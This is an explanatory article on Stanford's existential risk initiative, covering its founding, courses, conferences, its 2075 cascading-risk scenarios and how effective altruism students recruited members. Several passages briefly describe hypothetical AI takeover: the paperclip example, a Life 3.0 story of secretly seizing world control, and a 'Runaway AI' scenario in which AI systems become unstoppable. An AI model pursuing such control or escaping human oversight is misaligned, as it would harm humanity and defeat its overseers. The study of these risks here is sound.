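# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and student AI alignment research at Stanford

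## How the Stanford initiative began and what it set out to do

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a programme at Stanford University in which students and faculty study dangers that could end human civilisation, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). It began in May 2020 under two professors at the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Stanford's research centre on war, weapons and security policy. SERI pays students to do summer research and holds conferences. In 2021 it ran a trial of mentored research that grew into MATS, now an independent training programme for AI safety researchers. In 2022 members of the campus effective altruism club formed a second group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), which works only on AI. It is hard to establish how much difference any of this made, since students who care enough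 about AI to spend a summer on it might well have taken up AI safety research anyway.

### The main ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

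SERI often uses "existential risks" and "global catastrophic risks" interchangeably. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, the notice for this year's student fellowship, refers to "existential risks, or global catastrophic risks" and defines both as risks that could make civilisation collapse, without saying whether the collapse would be permanent. The organisers used a stricter standard to choose projects. SERI's *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*, an undated guide for applicants, asks for research that would lower, perhaps very slightly, the chance of extinction, permanent collapse or some other lasting loss of human potential. A study of the worst that solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) could do was within scope, but a study of how climate change is affecting health in California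 was not, however useful it might be. SERI's directors also did not consider COVID-19, which had emptied most of the campus by the time of the launch, an existential risk. They thought an engineered disease was a more likely threat to the species, as they explained in Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020).

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, from faults in today's products to future catastrophes. AI alignment is the part of that work that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The usual example of failure is a very capable system that wipes out humanity while pursuing a trivial goal, such as making paper clips. The system need not be conscious or hostile, only fixated on its task, according to a Washington Post story that the Anchorage Daily News carried in July 2023.

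Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and do it. Its clubs at many universities put much of their effort into helping students choose careers. Many members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. This view gives them a reason to worry about existential risk, since extinction would eliminate whatever good the future might hold.

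SERI's purpose is probably best described as field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows. A ten-week student project may affect what the student does next, even though it will not do much about a risk like nuclear war.

### Two professors and a class on extinction

Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, worked for five years in Pakistan and eight in Bangladesh before joining Stanford in 2012, according to Stanford University's *Stephen Luby*. The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), a student newspaper article about the class he later created, reports that he grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, the site of an air command base he considered especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles, which led him to think about extinction long before he had a professional reason to.

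In the summer of 2017 Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, and asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had just taken a job at Stanford and was still living in Michigan, accepted within half an hour. He was a historian of technology who had studied the role of computers in nuclear war and then spent some thirty years on climate change. Stanford University's *Paul Edwards* lists his books on both subjects and his work as a lead author for the United Nations climate panel. Luby knew pandemics, so between them they had expertise in three of the threats they planned to teach. Neither was an AI researcher, although Edwards's first book dealt with the military origins of the field.

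Accounts differ by a year on when the class started. According to the Washington Post story, Edwards joined in 2018 to help develop it, which may have been the year of preparation. Stanford News reported that students first took the class in spring 2019, when the two men expected 40 and got almost 100.

The initiative's two directors, Luby and Edwards, disagreed about AI, the risk for which its students became best known. Luby had counted it among the major threats from early on. Meetup's announcement of his February 2019 public lecture, *Can We Avert Imminent Human Extinction?*, listed "artificial super-intelligence" among the possible causes of human extinction by 2100, along with nuclear war, synthetic pathogens, cheap autonomous weapons and ecological collapse. Edwards was more skeptical. He had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but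 found that some cared more about human-level AI destroying humanity. In 2023 he told the Post's reporter that an AI takeover of enough computers to end humanity was "not happening", because too many humans would remain in the loop for 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat. By then Luby had rearranged his AI lessons to emphasize the imminent risks, and he said people didn't need to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. ChatGPT had changed Edwards's view too, but only as far as agreeing that there should be room to think about AI safety.

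### The students, the funder and the launch

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student named most often in accounts of the initiative, arrived at Stanford in 2015 to train as a doctor. After his first year he began to doubt that medicine was the best way to help people, searched the web for the most impactful careers and found 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. He went to a few meetings of the campus effective altruism club but felt out of his depth, and was only loosely involved for about three years. In 2019 he took another member's place at a retreat for club organisers, where he learned that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports such clubs, would pay people to run them. From September 2019 a grant paid him to organise for 20 hours a week, instead of the teaching assistantship he had planned for his master's year. He gave this account in a podcast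 interview with 80,000 Hours.

The club gained a paid and energetic organiser a few months after the extinction class filled up. The account of what happened next comes mainly from Luby's recollection in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). The class had drawn more interest than he and Edwards expected. Then "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan," got in touch. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, also approached Luby. Those conversations led to the idea of helping students who took global catastrophic risk seriously to build their skills.

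Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in December 2019. SERI launched on 15 May 2020, a date also given in its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

### Who founded it

According to the professors, SERI grew out of their class. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, in which Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SERI to donors, gives this account, and The Stanford Daily reported much the same within three weeks of the launch. Open Philanthropy's grant announcement supports it. The announcement named no students and said Luby and Edwards would use the money to expand their work into student research and a speaker series, which is more or less what SERI then did. Stanford staff reviewed the announcement before publication, so it is not a wholly outside view,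 but it concerns a decision made five months before SERI existed.

Stanford EA gives the rival account in *Meet the Team*, crediting "Kuhan and Stanford EA members" with founding the initiative. This is weak evidence for the word "founded", because the club was writing about its own alumni at least three years after the event, on an undated page where several other alumni entries are still template text.

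There is better evidence for the slightly smaller claim that Jeyapragasan was one of several people who designed SERI. The launch report in The Stanford Daily described SERI as an alliance of CISAC, the Science, Technology and Society programme that Edwards directed, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. It also described Jeyapragasan as leading some of the work on the summer programme. Two days later the editors amended the article to make clear that he had helped to design SERI with others, and that he had not connected Luby and Edwards with Open Philanthropy's money. This fits Jeyapragasan's own account to 80,000 Hours, in which he marvelled that students with only about a year's involvement in the movement had been organising "one of the few programmes on existential risk" in the world.

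Much of the disagreement is therefore about word choice. The professors held the university posts, and the class and the grant were in their names. It is hard to see how a student club could have placed a programme inside CISAC without them. The students did much of the work of designing and running it. It is unclear whether Luby and Edwards would have gone beyond teaching if neither the club nor the funder had written to them. Luby's recollection, given within days of the launch and with no obvious reason to flatter the students, suggests that the push came at least partly from outside. But he was not sure which student had contacted him, and the public record shows little about who proposed what between the spring class and the December grant.

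### The remit, the promises and the choice of CISAC

SERI adopted the four subjects of the class. CISAC now lists them as nuclear war, an infectious disease pandemic, "hostile or uncontrolled deployments of artificial intelligence", and climate change together with other environmental damage that thriving civilisations would not survive. AI was not a particular focus in 2020. Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that scores of students had applied for the first summer's research places, with ideas on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change.

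The initiative made modest promises at its launch: a speaker series, paid summer projects for 10 to 20 undergraduates, and a link to Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, a new concentration within the Science, Technology and Society degree. The organisers also hoped for ties with groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, headed by a former US energy secretary. About 20 undergraduates belonged to SERI that June, some from the class and some from the effective altruism club. Amy Dunphy, a member, told The Stanford Daily that the aim was a community of people who approached the problem from different angles and also liked spending time together.

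Among donors, Founders Pledge made a more ambitious case for SERI. It argued that SERI could help create an academic discipline where hardly any existed, and a "talent pipeline" of students who would give all or part of their careers to these risks. A programme at Stanford might also prompt other leading universities to copy it. The charity acknowledged that undergraduates who become interested through SERI may not be able to have any effect for many years, and that SERI may be only one of several influences on their careers. The same uncertainty applies to every later claim about what the Stanford programmes achieved.

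The founders do not seem to have explained why they chose a security centre over the computer science department, but the most likely reason is that they already had a place at the centre. Open Philanthropy noted in its first grant announcement that both men were CISAC fellows and that it had supported the centre before. CISAC also suited the subject matter, since it had worked on nuclear weapons from the start and had later added biosecurity and cybersecurity, whereas only one of the four risks fitted naturally in a computer science department. It is also unclear who in computer science would have taken the programme on. In the story that the Anchorage Daily News carried, Gabriel Mukobi, who organised SAIA, complained as late as 2023 that Stanford lagged behind the University of California, Berkeley, where younger faculty members were doing alignment research.

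CISAC had also begun with a class. According to its own history, a political scientist, a physicist and a law professor found during the Vietnam War that students at campus teach-ins knew little about war or how governments make security policy. In 1970 they started a class on arms control. The Ford Foundation then funded a course and textbook, and later a programme of training and research, which had become a permanent centre by 1983. Half a century after that first class, Luby and Edwards followed much the same path from a class to a foundation grant to a programme, at a centre whose mission already included training the next generation of security specialists.

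### Timeline to 2026

- **Summer 2017:** Luby invites Edwards to teach a class on human extinction.
- **Spring 2019:** Students take the class for the first time.
- **December 2019:** Open Philanthropy makes its first grant for Luby and Edwards's work with students.
- **15 May 2020:** SERI launches at CISAC.
- **2021:** SERI holds its Stanford Existential Risks Conference in April, and runs the trial that becomes MATS.
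- **Summer 2022:** Mukobi announces SAIA.
- **July 2023:** The Washington Post reports Edwards's news that a postdoctoral fellow will teach a class on alignment in the computer science department the following term, as "a regular Stanford class".
- **2026:** The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative devotes its symposium to emerging technologies, with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as first speaker and sessions on AI, weapons of mass destruction, energy and biodefence. Its summer fellowship offers Stanford students $8,000 for ten weeks of research.

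## Faculty courses, conferences and research on combined risks

### The extinction class

Luby and Edwards taught Preventing Human Extinction as THINK 65. The course satisfied a first-year requirement called Thinking Matters and also counted towards Stanford's breadth requirements in scientific method and social inquiry. Because students could take it simply to fill a requirement, it could reach people who had never thought about extinction, while a club focused on AI risk mostly attracts people who already worry about AI.

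*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the course syllabus for the spring in which SERI launched, lists 19 lectures over ten weeks, all on Zoom because of the pandemic. Besides two lectures a week, students had two discussion sections with one of five teaching fellows. The course covered pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI, in that order, with two lectures on each. The other 11 lectures were mainly about why people think badly about catastrophes and what anyone can do about them.

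The readings were mostly short and non-technical. For the lecture on synthetic biology, students read how Canadian researchers had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA for $100,000. For nuclear war, they had a timeline of accidental close calls, an article on nuclear winter, and an exercise on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides both end up worse off because they can't trust each other. Edwards covered the limits of laws and treaties in the climate lectures.

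Much of the rest concerned cognitive biases, such as the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Nobody remembers a nuclear winter, and Luby told Stanford News that peer-reviewed papers do little to help people picture one. He and Edwards therefore assigned fiction by Ray Bradbury, Margaret Atwood and David Mitchell alongside the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They also taught students to distrust "silver bullet" solutions and look for "silver buckshot", meaning many partial measures combined. For example, Edwards told The Stanford Daily that huge changes in people's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic had cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8%, so deeper cuts would have to come from changes in infrastructure.

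In week eight, near the end of THINK 65, Luby asked whether people should try to prevent extinction at all, and whether it matters if humans die out sooner rather than later. Longtermists start from an answer to these questions, but the course covered them in one lecture. Students read a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny on reducing the risk of extinction and an essay by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks much of what people value depends on others living after them.

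A single written project made up 60% of the grade. Each student picked a threat, compiled an annotated bibliography, wrote an essay on a pathway to extinction and the obstacles to preventing it, and revised and extended the essay into a final paper. Henry Bradley wrote about a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Zixian Ma examined whether a misaligned AI system could cause human extinction.

### What students learned about AI

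Luby gave both AI lectures in 2020. He began the first with the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks, and moved on to whether an AI can have goals and how it might come to far exceed human intelligence. The two readings, on more current topics, were a Vox article by Kelsey Piper about autonomous weapons and an essay by Elsa Kania on whether China's ambitions in AI threatened democracy.

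The second lecture, a week later, was entirely about superintelligence. Luby covered the possible outcomes, some common myths, and the "limited opportunity to learn from experience" with such a system. Students read parts of *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, including its opening story about a team that secretly builds a powerful AI and uses it to take control of the world.

Luby put a lecture between these on why people don't take extinction scenarios seriously, and a lecture on the difficulty of forecasting came right after them. The order may just have been a result of scheduling, but AI was the threat with the least history to go on, so this was a sensible place to discuss forecasting.

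The reading list had no technical work on alignment, and "What to do?" was the last item in the second lecture. A student could finish the course with a reason to worry about AI but little idea of what alignment researchers do. Even so, Vinjai Vale, who took the class as a freshman, told Stanford News a year later that it had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. This is one student's account, published by the university's own news service, but it is more direct than most evidence about the Stanford programmes because Vale named the class as the cause.

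Luby's later reordering of his AI lessons was probably a smaller change than it sounds, since his two AI lectures in 2020 had already started with narrow AI and killer robots. The larger change was the addition of AI courses outside his class. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page now lists four courses by its own professors and postdoctoral researchers, three of them about AI. Max Lamparth teaches introductions to AI safety and AI governance. Anna Ferl teaches about AI as part of a social system, including the question of who or what has agency when people work with machines.

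Stanford still offers the original class, now as COLLEGE 107. A degree concentration grew out of the class, and its course list, Stanford STS's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)*, schedules COLLEGE 107 for spring 2027 with Luby as the only instructor. SERI's page still lists both men as instructors. In 2020, students examined psychological and social barriers. The current description also includes political and economic barriers and no longer mentions role-playing.

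### What the directors disagree about

Edwards, who ranks climate change above rogue AI, doubts that AI will take over because he expects humans to stay in the loop. His forecast is more about how people will use computers than how capable AI will become. It could be wrong even without anything like a takeover, if companies and governments hand over one decision after another for convenience. The description of SERI's AI safety course is based on the premise that people are already delegating more to AI, which fits badly with Edwards's forecast.

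Luby's point about learning from experience supports the opposite view. People made nuclear weapons and aircraft safer partly by studying accidents. If humanity could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligent system, nobody could learn from it, and waiting for clear evidence of danger would be a poor policy. This argument is weaker if Edwards is right about humans in the loop, because they could then notice and correct smaller failures. The directors' disagreement therefore depends largely on how much control people will give up and how quickly, which neither man's expertise in epidemics or climate can settle.

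Edwards also objected to how people in AI safety argue. In a story carried by the Anchorage Daily News, he said that online forums worked as a kind of peer review, with authors revising their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the writing was, but complained that experts never vetted it, which made for "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." This is a fair reason to trust the forum arguments less, although it doesn't show that they are wrong. Edwards did call AI's more immediate dangers "ultraserious".

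The two seem closer on the role of universities. In an article from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, Luby describes governments as short-sighted, non-governmental organisations as short of money, and corporations as having no incentive to protect humanity. He thinks universities may be the best place to look for solutions because they have many kinds of expertise and a steady supply of young people with fresh ideas.

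### From a virtual conference to a Bay Area symposium

SERI held its first Stanford Existential Risks Conference online on 17 and 18 April 2021. Attendance was free but required an application, and those accepted could ask for a copy of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Besides talks and panels, the organisers offered one-to-one meetings to connect mentors with students, funders with grantees and employers with recruits.

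The effective altruism movement supplied part of the audience. In *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?*, an organiser posting on the EA Forum as kuhanj (2021) asked readers to suggest questions because so many people trying to reduce existential risk were active there. The announcement highlighted four speakers: Ord, the former NATO deputy secretary general Rose Gottemoeller, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Both researchers were known for work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want.

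The conference in February 2022 was also virtual. Its announcement, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, describes it as mainly for faculty, graduate students and professionals, with some places for undergraduates who already knew the subject well. Russell spoke again, as did William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the organisers introduced as a philanthropist and the richest person in the world under 30. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

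The 2023 conference looked much more like an academic meeting. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* announced in-person and online sessions, more than 40 speakers and panellists besides the keynotes, and discussions of the ethics of "radical longtermism". The keynote speakers were Luby and Edwards, along with the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of civilisations, and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who writes about nuclear weapons and space. None of them was an AI researcher, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier.

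The published papers had a similar balance. The conference proceedings, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, contain 19 papers between the introduction and conclusion, two of which have AI in the title. David Luxton and Eleanor Watson wrote about the psychological effects of very disruptive AI, and Ondrej Bohdal and colleagues wrote about fairness in AI and what it means for society in the long run. Edwards wrote about whether climate change is ungovernable. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, also contributed a paper, so the faculty were not giving a platform only to the movement's supporters.

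SERI also published proceedings for its 2024 conference. By April 2025 the event had become a one-day symposium with experts from the San Francisco Bay Area. The first 180 people to register could attend for free, and everyone else could watch a live stream. The symposium covered how global problems interact with one another and with the policies meant to solve them.

The 2026 symposium, on 3 April, filled its in-person places in advance. Excluding the opening and closing remarks, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative scheduled eight sessions with 16 speakers, totalling 315 minutes. Two sessions, totalling 90 minutes, had AI in the title. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, and Barry Pavel of the research organisation RAND spoke in "AI and Geopolitics". The political scientist Rob Reich and the legal scholar Florence G'sell spoke in the session on AI's effects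 on society. With Russell's half-hour opening talk on emerging technology, the three sessions took up 120 minutes, a little under two-fifths of the time.

Russell and Gottemoeller were on the programme in both 2021 and 2026, but the AI topics had changed. Judging by their titles and speakers, the two AI sessions in 2026 were about rivalry between states and about law, ethics and institutions. No session title mentioned alignment. The symposium still did some recruiting, through a lunchtime poster session for student researchers and tables for campus clubs, but it no longer relied on well-known alignment researchers to attract people. Students who wanted to learn the technical side would have had to do so elsewhere.

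### Risks that set each other off

The 2023 conference covered how one risk might amplify or reduce another. THINK 65 had already included a lecture on measures that would help against several threats at once. Researchers use the term "cascading risks" for connected dangers in which damage to one system spreads to others. The standard small-scale example is the 2010 eruption of an Icelandic volcano, whose ash disrupted air transport and then supply chains.

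SERI's main research on the subject was the Stanford Cascading Risk Study. Luby was the principal investigator and Trond Arne Undheim, a research fellow at SERI, ran it from day to day with money from Open Philanthropy. According to Undheim (2023), in *Scenarios 2075*, it combined a literature review, an online survey, focus groups, interviews, case studies and even a board game. At the centre were five stories about how civilisation might go wrong by 2075:

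- **Growth and Collapse:** nearly 30 years of rapid growth end when a disaster with a new energy technology sets off a worldwide contraction.
- **Climate Cataclysm:** famine, extreme weather, war and disease reinforce one another and shrink the population to a fifth of its 2025 level.
- **World War:** a regional war in 2055 turns nuclear, bringing nuclear winter and financial collapse.
- **Runaway AI:** around 2050 AI systems become unstoppable with the help of social groups that finance them and share their aims.
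- **Synthetic Biology Unleashed in the Wild:** artificial compounds escape from two laboratories, interfere with photosynthesis and contaminate drinking water.

In the AI story, unlike the one about paper clips, the AI is "aligned" with a powerful faction, and the danger comes from their partnership. General intelligence doesn't arrive until about mid-century, a timetable that looks dated given how fast AI has advanced since 2023.

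The survey gives the scenarios only limited support. Undheim reports that the 145 respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, though they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Technology worried them most, especially the combination of AI and biotechnology. Undheim calls them an expert sample, but the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's recruitment page, *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, also invited students, activists and executives. Respondents agreed that the forces in the five stories mattered, which is not surprising because the survey included summaries of them. Their doubts about 2075 are more informative, since one might expect the stories to push them the other way.

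### How the 2075 model works

Undheim and a colleague, Taimur Ahmad, then tried to quantify the stories. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075* (2024), they asked how many disasters it would take to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They chose 19 indicators with historical data, including world GDP, trade, population, armed conflicts, carbon dioxide levels, the number of transistors on a chip and the adult obesity rate.

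They calculated a compound annual growth rate for each indicator and projected it to 2075. At a growth rate *g*, a quantity grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t* over *t* years. A disaster changes *g* by 50% if the shock is "high", 30% if it is "medium" and up to 10% if it is "low". They based the duration of the damage on the Great Depression, assuming that it lasts about a decade and is worst in the first five to seven years.

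These assumptions strongly affect the results. In most of the single-disaster scenarios, a shock slows growth without reversing it. The paper gives 3.5% as the past growth rate of world GDP, so a high shock would cut it to 1.75%. If that lasted for 25 years, the economy would still be about 54% larger, compared with 136% larger without the shock. World war is an exception, because Undheim and Ahmad assumed an 80% fall in GDP by 2070 in that scenario.

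To combine disasters, they put the indicators on a common scale, grouped them into indices for areas such as the economy and governance, and gave GDP the most weight in the economic index. They then made growth negative across the indices and allowed hardly any rebound before 2075. For a final "monster" scenario in which all five disasters happen, they multiplied the damage by a further factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

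The combination of runaway AI and synthetic biology goes like this:

1. In the 2020s the two technologies grow quickly and help each other. Scientists make progress on cancer, develop crops that can withstand climate change and begin to repair damaged ecosystems.
2. In 2037 a laboratory leaks a synthetic compound. AI has sped up the biological process so much that nobody can contain it.
3. By 2050 science is still advancing, but people have retreated into virtual lives. Governments start to lose authority as the public questions how they handled the leak and the changing climate.
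4. In 2067 a second leak completes the ecological disaster.
5. By 2075 synthetic compounds have contaminated nearly the whole ecosystem and only a global elite has enough drinking water. The economy, which had grown for most of the period, stagnates and can no longer support even a shrinking population.

In the model, growth is very fast at first and the later decline is correspondingly steep. The scenario is a cascade because, in step two, AI turns a local accident into a global one. The model doesn't test that step, because Undheim and Ahmad wrote it into the story and then chose growth rates to match. When they modelled the synthetic biology disaster alone, GDP stayed at or above its normal path, because they assumed that new markets would outweigh the losses and left out the long-term ecological damage. It is hard to believe that the economy would boom while photosynthesis was failing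 across the planet. The paper also dates the first leak to 2047 in the original story and 2037 in the combined one.

Their main result is that the world recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years but may not recover from several close together. Since they allowed a recovery in the first case and almost ruled it out in the second, this is closer to an assumption than a finding. The answer to their main question also varies. If two simultaneous disasters do twice the damage of one, severe effects begin at five to seven disasters. With a modest interaction between them, three to five are enough for a path towards extinction, and in the conclusion the answer becomes "two or more". None of the scenarios, including the monster scenario, reaches extinction.

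Undheim and Ahmad admit much of this. They describe the model as a set of if-then conditions, not a prediction, acknowledge that they measured damage only through economic growth and decline, and call for later work that uses more indicators and counts deaths. They advise spreading effort across several risks and favouring measures that address shared causes, because nobody can know in advance which danger most needs stopping. That advice is reasonable, though past collapses such as Rome's, which historians attribute to many causes, support it better than the model does. It doesn't settle whether any particular student should specialise in AI, because a field can spread its effort across many risks while each person in it works on one.

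The scenarios were also used for training. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, Undheim called for 25 volunteers to spend seven hours in Stanford's emergency operations centre, each hour representing a day. Runaway AI, a pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash would arrive within days of one another. Participants would give up their phones, eat field rations and stay until the end. He particularly wanted people with senior experience in government, business or health care, though students could apply.

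The Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* is a selection of publications from Luby's research group and its work with SERI. It lists 11 items for 2024, many of them on combined risks. Undheim wrote or co-wrote five of the 11, and six have AI or language models in the title. It lists only three items for 2025: a piece by Dan Zimmer on Michel Foucault and the politics of human extinction, a study of flooding and climate distress among adolescents in Bangladesh, and a review of emergency care for people injured by explosives. None of the three is about AI or by Undheim, and the selection has nothing yet for 2026. The work on cascades may have depended largely on Undheim.

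## How student organisers recruited undergraduates, and where some went

Luby and Edwards's class could interest a first-year student in human extinction, but it ended after ten weeks. Stanford EA, the campus effective altruism club, did much of the follow-up. The club and SERI are hard to separate in this period. Jeyapragasan, who ran the club from 2019 and later became SERI's only full-time employee, wrote in August 2021 that club members had started and run most of SERI's programmes.

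His is the fullest account of how the club grew. He was describing his own success to other organisers he wanted to encourage, but he was fairly open about what had gone wrong. Until 2019, he wrote, the club had one real organiser, Jake McKinnon. It held poorly attended weekly discussions and occasional talks, and went a few years without gaining a committed member. McKinnon then started looking for successors and spent a lot of time talking to a few curious members, including Jeyapragasan. McKinnon later said his biggest regret from college was leaving this until his last year.

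Jeyapragasan took the job partly because of what organisers call the multiplier effect. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, and persuading someone to change theirs takes far less time. He estimated that he spent about 40 hours a week on effective altruism while finishing his master's degree. This was twice what his grant paid for, although it included reading and socialising, and he thought a basic version of the job would take 10 to 20 hours. Two years at 40 hours a week is about 4,000 hours, so one changed career would add 20 times as many hours as he put in. This assumes that the recruit would not have entered the field anyway, stays in it for a whole career and does the work about as well as the recruiter would have.

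### First contact

If one sentence about effective altruism might interest someone at Stanford, Jeyapragasan wanted them to know the club existed. He described his methods in a 2022 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Kuhan Jeyapragasan on effective altruism university groups*. He spent the summer of 2019 reading and talking to organisers elsewhere, and when term began he sent many personal messages and emails and posted often on Facebook. William MacAskill happened to be speaking at Stanford on the day of a fair for service clubs, so the organisers used flyers and cardboard signs at the fair to advertise his talk.

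He came to think that the first weeks of the year matter far more than the rest, because students are choosing clubs and making friends and don't yet have much coursework. Stanford starts about three weeks later than most US universities, and some organisers used the gap to travel to other campuses and help the clubs there with advertising and introductory talks.

Organisers pitched students on careers, which in Jeyapragasan's experience got a much better response than appeals for donations. Many students had little money, and talk of giving tended to raise awkward questions about inequality and who should decide how to spend other people's wealth. Students already had to choose a career, and he thought universities gave them very little help with it.

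The club's main advertisement was an introductory talk, modelled on one by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The first two online versions drew about 50 students on average and brought in many sign-ups for the club's course, Jeyapragasan reported in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*, which he posted in late 2020 under the forum name kuhanj. He gave the talk every quarter after that, each time offering a private conversation to anyone who wanted one.

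### From a course to a career plan

The club called its course an introductory fellowship, which made it sound more prestigious than it was. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* describes the usual format as six to ten weeks of readings and weekly discussions in groups of three to ten. The organisers of a later online version dropped the word "fellowship" because it suggested funding and tough selection.

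In their first attempt, Stanford's organisers put 15 to 20 students in one weekly discussion and paid for catering. Only one student became more involved afterwards, largely through a friendship with a committee member. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five students per organiser, and had the most success with three. Attendance improved, more people did the reading, and students made friends with the organisers. After that, five to ten Stanford students usually asked to do more at the end of each course, and one to three a quarter became highly engaged organisers. The club was changing in other ways at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the smaller groups. One commenter on his account worried that a single dropout would demoralise a group of three.

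Students who finished the course could take a more advanced one, join a career-planning programme, or enter a "sib-fam", which matched new members with experienced ones. The last stage was a place on the board. Board members ran the earlier stages for the next intake, so each successful course increased the number of people the club could teach.

The organisers also used reading groups to keep people involved. They ran one on Ord's *The Precipice* and opened it to people outside Stanford, who made up over half of the participants. Attendance fell over the weeks, and Jeyapragasan thought that a group of only Stanford students would have become too small for a discussion. Graduates of the introductory course started a reading group on AI safety. An online social event with Cambridge students led to a biosecurity group with members from several universities. Members also wrote syllabuses for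 groups on AI governance and on existential risk and the social sciences.

Jeyapragasan considered one-to-one conversations even more important. Nearly all the turning points in his own involvement had come from reading or from such conversations. In them, an organiser could answer a student's particular objections, show how to plan a real career around abstract ideas such as opportunity cost, and suggest something specific to apply for.

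Organisers then introduced the club's keenest members to professionals and funders, pointed those about to graduate to the 80,000 Hours job board, and helped some get places at outside workshops, including a series on AI risk for computer scientists. The club also ran retreats, using notes borrowed from Yale's club. One member got funding to run a summer programme for high-school students. Jeyapragasan was also setting up a database so that every quarter the club could contact people who had drifted away.

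Much of this depended on friendship. Members had a default time and dining hall for lunch every day, and some lived together during the pandemic. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was uneasy about recommending shared housing. He thought it could cause romantic drama, make it hard to get away from the work and lead people to lose their friends outside the movement. Jeyapragasan replied that students normally live with their friends. Todd then narrowed his objection to people who lived only with other effective altruists while effective altruism was also their main activity. That worry is reasonable in a recruitment programme, because people whose housing and friends all come from one movement have more to lose if they decide its arguments are wrong.

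### What went wrong

Some activities drew little participation. The weekly discussions still had poor turnout in 2020, and when the club paired members for weekly one-to-one talks, many pairs never met.

By 2022 Jeyapragasan had a larger regret, telling 80,000 Hours that he had neglected the club's most committed members by trying to turn it into a "factory of impact", with very big programmes and as much outreach as possible. He expected most of the good to come from a small number of people thinking hard about the problems, so by his own reasoning this was a serious mistake. In 2021 he had already advised favouring deep involvement over shallow, but in the same document he celebrated a course open to the whole world and a conference with more than 1,000 attendees.

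Jeyapragasan also seems to have become more cautious about persuasion. In 2021 he had suggested judging a club by how many members were highly engaged in the movement and planning careers around doing the most good. In the interview, the host raised a critic's argument that this sort of measure makes organisers think about converting people instead of informing them. Jeyapragasan agreed with much of it, saying that organisers should admit what they don't know and that thoughtful students can tell when they are hearing a sales pitch. He still defended presenting arguments in a compelling way, since logic alone often fails to change what people do. He also pointed out that students rarely have time to study the counterarguments properly, which is a problem for any movement that relies on them to explain its ideas to their peers.

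### Who started EA Virtual Programs

When the pandemic closed the campus in spring 2020, the club moved its introductory course online and let anyone join. Clubs at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus University helped run it, and over a dozen organisers from other countries completed it. That autumn, EA Blue, a student group in the Philippines, based its first course partly on Stanford's. Stanford's course peaked at 300 participants in one term, which Jeyapragasan remembered as "pretty chaotic".

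Stanford EA says that Jeyapragasan and its members "incubated" EA Virtual Programs, the Centre for Effective Altruism's online courses. Chua and Abele (2021), who ran the courses, write that the programme began when they helped Stanford with its open introductory course and Oxford with its open advanced one. In its update for early 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) credited the launch to Emma Abele, who led the club at Brown University and worked for the Centre as a contractor.

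"Incubated" is fair if it means that Stanford ran one of the two courses the programme grew out of. Jeyapragasan's 2021 claim that the club had run all of the first global rounds is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. A year later he made a weaker claim, calling Stanford's open course "at least somewhat instrumental".

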